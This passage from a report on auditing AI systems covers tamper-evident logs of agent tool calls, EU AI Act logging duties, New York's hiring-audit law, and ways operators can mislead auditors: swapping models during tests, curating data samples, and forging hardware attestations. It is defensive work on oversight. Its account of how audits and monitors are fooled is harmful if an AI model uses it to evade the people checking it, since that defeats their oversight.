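Researchers have measured the drawbacks of such protection mainly in small tests. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source layer that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. The layer allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, then signs the record and adds it to a SHA-256 chain. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls.

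Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99%, although a chart in the paper gives slightly different figures. A language model often takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the booking agent's users would hardly notice the delay.

This result is weaker evidence about tamper-evident logging than it may appear. Yuan and colleagues say they timed extracting the call, its round trip to the checking service, classifying it and checking it against the rules. They do not list signing or saving the record, so the 8.3 milliseconds may not include either. They ran the test on a local deployment and do not report how Aegis performs with many agents at once, a distant server or a log that has grown for years. The median also leaves out the wait for human review, for which Aegis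 allows five minutes. The clerk took longer than that to approve the 17-day booking described earlier.

Nian and colleagues cite the same measurement as evidence that auditable agents are practical. The two papers share authors, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

The chain in Aegis may also not protect the whole record. In the paper's printed code, the hash covers the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash. It does not cover the decision to allow or block the call, so someone might be able to change that decision without breaking the chain. An auditor should check which fields a hash covers. Aegis also cannot record calls that bypass its software.

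Other measurements suggest that the cryptography takes little time and that saving the record durably takes longer. All the checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* for a request with one tool call took about 0.17 milliseconds on a laptop. Shaw, also using a laptop, measured a median of 15.6 milliseconds to add one entry to a chain and save it durably. Most of that time was spent on communication with the database and other processing, not on the final write to disk.

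Shaw's complete service could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The hospital's log gains an entry only about once every 52 seconds, so the service should be fast enough to protect it.

### When the hospital has to delete a letter

Permanent records conflict with duties to delete personal data. A patient may be entitled to have a letter erased, or the period for which the hospital can keep it may end. If the letter is part of a log entry, deleting it breaks the chain. But the hospital may also have to keep its logs. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, under rules that will start to apply in December 2027.

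The usual compromise is to store a hash of the letter in the log and the letter itself somewhere the hospital can delete it. The audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues allows this separation. *aiAuthZ* keeps the encrypted content next to each entry, but its chain covers only a hash of the content and the decision. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content and adds an entry to record the erasure, and the chain still verifies.

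This does not always remove the personal data. If the deleted content was a six-digit patient number, anyone could hash all one million possibilities and see which one matched. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, then deleting both. But the remaining time, clinic and decision may still identify a patient, and cryptography cannot settle whether the law allows the hospital to keep them.

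A deletion request may also reach only some of the places where data is stored, and a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that retain information between tasks. The hospital might erase the letter but leave its diagnosis in the agent's notes, a monthly summary or a backup.

Deletion also deprives the auditor of evidence. The auditor could still use the log to prove that the classifier ranked letter 48213 as routine, but not to establish whether the letter had "urgent" in the margin. A copy from the family doctor would match the hash only if it was identical to the last byte and someone had kept the random value. The hospital should therefore suspend deletion for any case under investigation, and the auditor should check whether erasures became more frequent after a complaint.

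### Records that outlive their signatures

A hospital may keep records for longer than its signature algorithm remains secure. If someone learned to forge the hospital's signatures, an auditor could no longer rely on them to tell a genuine March entry from a backdated forgery.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether a particular log is affected. The companies said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the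 US National Security Agency had called for a faster transition and urged operators of national security systems to make their algorithms easier to replace (Otto, 2026).

The hospital can prepare for its signature algorithm becoming insecure by storing the algorithm's name with every signature. While the old algorithm is still secure, the hospital should sign the latest hash again with a newer algorithm and send the result to a witness, so that nobody has to trust the hospital about the date. If the hospital waits until signatures can be forged, the new signature could protect forged entries.

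A weakness in the hash function would be harder to deal with, because the hospital would have to hash the original content again, which it could not do for letters it had already erased.

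## What regulators and outside auditors can see and verify

A well-protected log is useful to a regulator only if the hospital has to keep it and hand it over. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the AI Act, whose strictest rules are for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including some in hiring, policing and access to public services. AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

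If the hospital is in the EU, the classifier could be high-risk on either of two grounds. Annex III covers the triage of emergency patients, though this may not extend to referral letters, and software that ranks patients by medical urgency may count as a medical device. If either ground applies, the hospital is both the provider and the deployer, because it trained the classifier for its own use.

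### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems days before they were due to start. Its recitals explain that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including monitoring after sale and most powers of national authorities |
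| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Logs, documentation and related duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The duty to monitor AI systems after sale has little practical effect yet, because the requirements that providers must check their systems against do not apply until later dates.

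Systems already in use are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant start date, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could keep an old classifier outside these rules indefinitely if it made no such change. The regulation does not specify whether retraining on new rows is a significant change, so an auditor would need the version history to judge whether the exemption still holds.

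### What the law requires in the records

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The article doesn't similarly require the hospital to log which clerk approved a late booking.

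The appliedAI Institute advises providers to use their risk assessment and the system's purpose to decide what to record. This is sensible, but a hospital that overlooks the risk of unapproved delays may also leave out the approval field its own rule depends on.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It also argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Such failures are a good reason for the hospital to record more, but Article 12 does not clearly require it to.

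Article 12 also sets no file format and does not mention hashes, signatures or outside witnesses. A plain text file that an administrator can edit might satisfy its wording, although the Act's separate cybersecurity rules could require better protection.

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may have to be longer, and data protection law can change it. If the hospital kept its logs for only six months, it could delete the entry for a 23 March booking from 23 September onwards, and the entry might be gone by the time a patient complained in October.

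The technical documentation is more detailed. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the origin of the training data, and how the data was labelled and cleaned. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible, which could help the auditor find out who accepted the lack of a test on handwritten letters. But the annex requires only a general description of the datasets, so a provider could comply without keeping the row-level links that would reveal a deleted letter. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

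Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Where relevant, they must examine how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could help expose faults between the hospital's language model and its classifier. The article sets no accuracy threshold, sample size or frequency of checks. The EU has also dropped its plan for a binding template for monitoring plans and will instead issue a voluntary one, due in 2027.

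The supplier of the language model may hold records that the hospital needs. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The hospital could use this requirement to ask for version identifiers and notice of changes. The Act does not list these items, so whether the hospital gets them depends largely on what it can negotiate.

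### Where the logging standards stand

Standards could fill some of these gaps. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

Two standards for AI system logging are in preparation, one international and one European. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes the international one as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The European one, EN 18229-1, is meant to become a harmonised standard. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, EN 18229-1 refers to the international standard and covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what deployers should monitor.

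In June, Adam Leon Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The British version of the European draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 28 May. Both standards rely on the provider's own risk management, so they may leave the choice of many fields to the hospital. Neither StandICT.eu's abstract nor VDE's list of topics mentions protecting entries from alteration.

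### What authorities can demand

Independent organisations called notified bodies check some high-risk systems before they are sold. Of the uses listed in Annex III, the EU currently designates notified bodies only for biometric systems. Verma and colleagues therefore overstate these bodies' role when they describe them as responsible for systems in fields from education to policing. Most providers of other Annex III systems assess themselves, so an authority may not examine a system until something has gone wrong.

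ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* requires a provider, on a reasoned request from an authority, to supply the documents that show compliance and give access to the automatic logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control". A company that sells software to run on a hospital's own servers may have no logs to hand over, and the authority would then have to ask the hospital for them.

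The European Commission's *Article 74* gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data when their work requires it. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have not settled the question. The article does not mention the model's weights, which determine a neural network's behaviour far more than its source code does.

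The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger explicit powers over a narrower group of systems. It supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. Its officials may enter premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. The office can also appoint outside auditors. A national authority would normally supervise a hospital that builds its own classifier.

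Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can request information through the national authority. If the classifier seemed to rank women too low, one of them could obtain the relevant documents. The patient's family has no comparable right to the logs, although the Act gives some people affected by an AI-assisted decision a right to an explanation.

### New York's mandatory audits

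The EU's high-risk rules are too new for anyone to have studied their results, but New York City has enforced a narrower audit law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

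For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under a long-standing American guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144, however, sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and continue to use the tool.

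In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required publications from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only if an employer's tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

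The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement. According to the Comptroller's December 2025 report, the city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Kun argues that accountability requires the power to question, discuss and sanction. In New York, the public had little to question, and the agency rarely got as far as imposing sanctions. A public register of the tools in use, including those that employers consider exempt, would at least let people see when an audit is missing.

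### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor's conclusions generally depend on what they can examine. For example, the summaries published in New York contain selection rates, which may reveal a disparity but not its cause.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the system responds to the inputs tested | Rare faults, causes, and whether other users get the same model |
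| Logs | What the system recorded about past cases | Events that nobody recorded, and entries that were false from the start |
| Model internals | How a particular copy of the model works and where it fails | Whether that copy is the one in use, and how staff use its output |
| Staff and documents | Who approved what, and what they knew | Whether people followed the procedures they describe |

Suppose an auditor sends the hospital's pipeline 300 test letters and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for letters like those in the test. A rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100 wrong letters a month.

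With the classifier's weights, the auditor could search for failures more efficiently. They could calculate which changes to a row would lower its urgency score the most, then check whether real letters contain similar wording. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues for this kind of access and for information about how developers built and deployed the system. For the late appointment, though, the auditor would probably learn more from the logs and the booking staff than from the weights, because the question is what happened to one patient.

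### Passing an audit with a different model or different data

An operator can mislead an auditor under any of the four kinds of access by presenting something other than what it uses. A supplier could recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to a better model. It could also serve the approved model during the audit and switch most customers to a cheaper version afterwards. Quantisation, for example, makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer digits, which can slightly change its answers.

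A developer can openly submit one version of a model for testing and release another. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and described it as experimental and tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena later added it. Anyone who chose the public model because of the earlier ranking would have relied on a test of a different model.

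Data can mislead in the same way. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academic researchers left out about half of its US users. The company blamed an error, but the researchers had already used the data. The hospital could mislead the auditor more easily by providing 500 letters that it had handled well. To prevent this, the auditor should choose a random sample only after the hospital has committed to a complete list of letter numbers, for example by giving a witness a hash of the list. The auditor should also compare the list with the family doctors' records, since the hospital could have left letters out before committing to it.

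### Testing for a substituted model

If the auditor has a trusted copy of the model, they can compare its answers with those from the live service:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and runs each one several times on the trusted copy.
2. They send the same prompts to the live service, preferably from an ordinary account and mixed with normal requests.
3. Software measures the difference between the two sets of answers.
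4. The software shuffles the answers between the two sets many times to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce.
5. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the service is probably not running the same model in the same way.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy,

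MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the live service, k measures the similarity of two answers, and E is an average. Suppose k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. For one letter, the trusted copy writes "suspected cancer" 90% of the time and "?cancer" 10% of the time, while the live service writes them 60% and 40% of the time. Then MMD² = 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the two always wrote them equally often, it would be zero.

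With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected about three-quarters of the altered models. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. A quantised model or different software could also cause such a difference, so the result doesn't prove dishonesty. The test is cheap, since 25 prompts with ten answers each would need only 250 short responses.

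A supplier that substitutes the model only occasionally is much harder to catch. If it does so for a random share α of requests, the expected value of MMD² is multiplied by α². Substitution in 10% of requests would reduce the 0.18 in the example to 0.0018. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that text-only tests performed poorly against random substitution and quantisation.

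Some services also return the probability of each word or part of a word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these probabilities could reveal a change as small as one step of further training. Their test needs only one token of output per request, and they say it costs a thousandth as much as existing methods. The hospital could afford to run it every day if its supplier provides the probabilities. Without a trusted copy of the approved model, however, the hospital could tell only whether the model had changed since the last test, not whether it was the approved one to begin with.

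### Running the evaluation on attested hardware

Attested hardware, which can protect a logging program, can also link a test result to a particular model without giving the auditor the weights. An audit could work as follows:

1. The auditor and the supplier agree on the evaluation program and record its hash.
2. The supplier loads the encrypted weights into the isolated part of the machine, and the auditor loads the encrypted test letters.
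3. The program hashes the weights, runs the test and calculates the score.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the hashes of the program and weights, along with the score.
5. The auditor checks the signature using the chip maker's certificate.

The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the supplier never sees the test letters, so it cannot train the model on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind and used it to run standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model.

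The result applies only to the weights the program loaded. To connect it to the late patient's row, the live service would also have to run on attested hardware and supply a signed statement with the same weight hash. Otherwise, the supplier could pass the test with one model and serve another.

The extra computing time can be small. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. At 7%, a ten-hour evaluation would take 42 minutes longer. The engineering work is probably a larger burden, because the supplier has to move its service to suitable machines and have someone check the program.

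The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip and its surroundings. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that let them forge attestations for technologies from Intel and AMD. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is normally a strong obstacle, but in an audit the supplier may own the machine and have a reason to cheat. An independent data centre would therefore be a better place to run a high-stakes test.

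### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The auditor does not need to trust the supplier's hardware. Before the audit, the supplier publishes a commitment

c = Commit(W, r)

where W is the model's weights and r is a secret random value. The commitment reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the supplier cannot later find different weights that match it. For an input x and output y, the supplier then produces a proof of the statement

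there are W and r such that c = Commit(W, r) and y = f(W, x)

where f is the calculation that the model performs. The auditor checks the proof using c, x and y. If the check succeeds, they can be practically certain that the committed model produced y from x.

To produce the proof, the supplier must turn the model's arithmetic into a very large set of equations, which takes far longer than running the model. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) report proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kB. *zkGPT* (2025) reports a time of less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

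If each letter needed one 15-minute proof, proving a month's 10,000 letters would take 2,500 hours, or about 104 days on one machine. A random sample of 300 would take 75 hours. The supplier would have to commit to all the month's answers before learning which letters were in the sample. Otherwise, it could use the approved model only for the sampled letters. For the hospital's small classifier, proofs might be quick enough to cover every urgent letter.

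A proof that a model produced a particular output from a particular input does not show that the model is accurate or that the input is genuine. If a clerk submitted the wrong letter, the supplier could still correctly prove what the model produced from it. Many proof systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the auditor must confirm that the live service uses the same version of the model.

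| Method | What it can show | What the auditor must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution test | The live answers differ from those of a reference model | The reference answers, and that the service treats the auditor like other users | A few hundred requests, or fewer with probabilities |
| Attested hardware | A particular program and set of weights produced a result | The chip, its maker and the physical security of the machine | Often under 7% more computing time, plus engineering |
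| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced an output from an input | The proof method and its software | Up to 15 minutes per pass for a 13-billion-parameter model |

For now, the hospital could realistically run substitution tests itself and ask its supplier for attestation when it renews the contract. Proofs for a large language model seem practical only for occasional disputed cases.

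### What operators may keep secret

Operators have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. Kun notes that disclosure for accountability can conflict with safety, intellectual property and privacy. The hospital's letters contain diagnoses that patients shared in confidence. A competitor with a copy of the supplier's weights could use the model without paying to develop it. A detailed account of the supplier's filters could help an attacker get round them. Every additional auditor who holds a copy of such material also increases the risk of a leak.

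Auditors can answer that the risk of a leak is a reason to control access, but often not to refuse it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors examine a model with little such risk. An auditor could, for instance, inspect the weights on the supplier's premises without taking a copy, or run queries on patient data and take away only totals. The AI Act similarly requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential and allows them to access data remotely, subject to security safeguards.

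When an auditor's access is confidential, the public has to rely on the auditor's word. If the supplier can also block publication, as some operators have done, patients may never learn about problems the audit found. The contract should therefore specify which details the supplier may remove, and guarantee that the auditor can publish the scope, the main findings and a note of any access the supplier refused. A supplier can reasonably keep its model weights secret, but it has a much weaker case for withholding the error rate on urgent letters.

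Privacy creates a harder conflict in tests for bias. Article 4a, which the EU added to the Act in July 2026, allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when they cannot do so with other data. But they may not give other parties access to it under this provision, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An outside auditor repeating the hospital's test would therefore need another legal basis for using the data, and might find it already deleted. Before deleting the data, the hospital could run a test designed by the auditor and keep the program, the totals and a signed result. The auditor could check these records later but could not use them to answer a different question.
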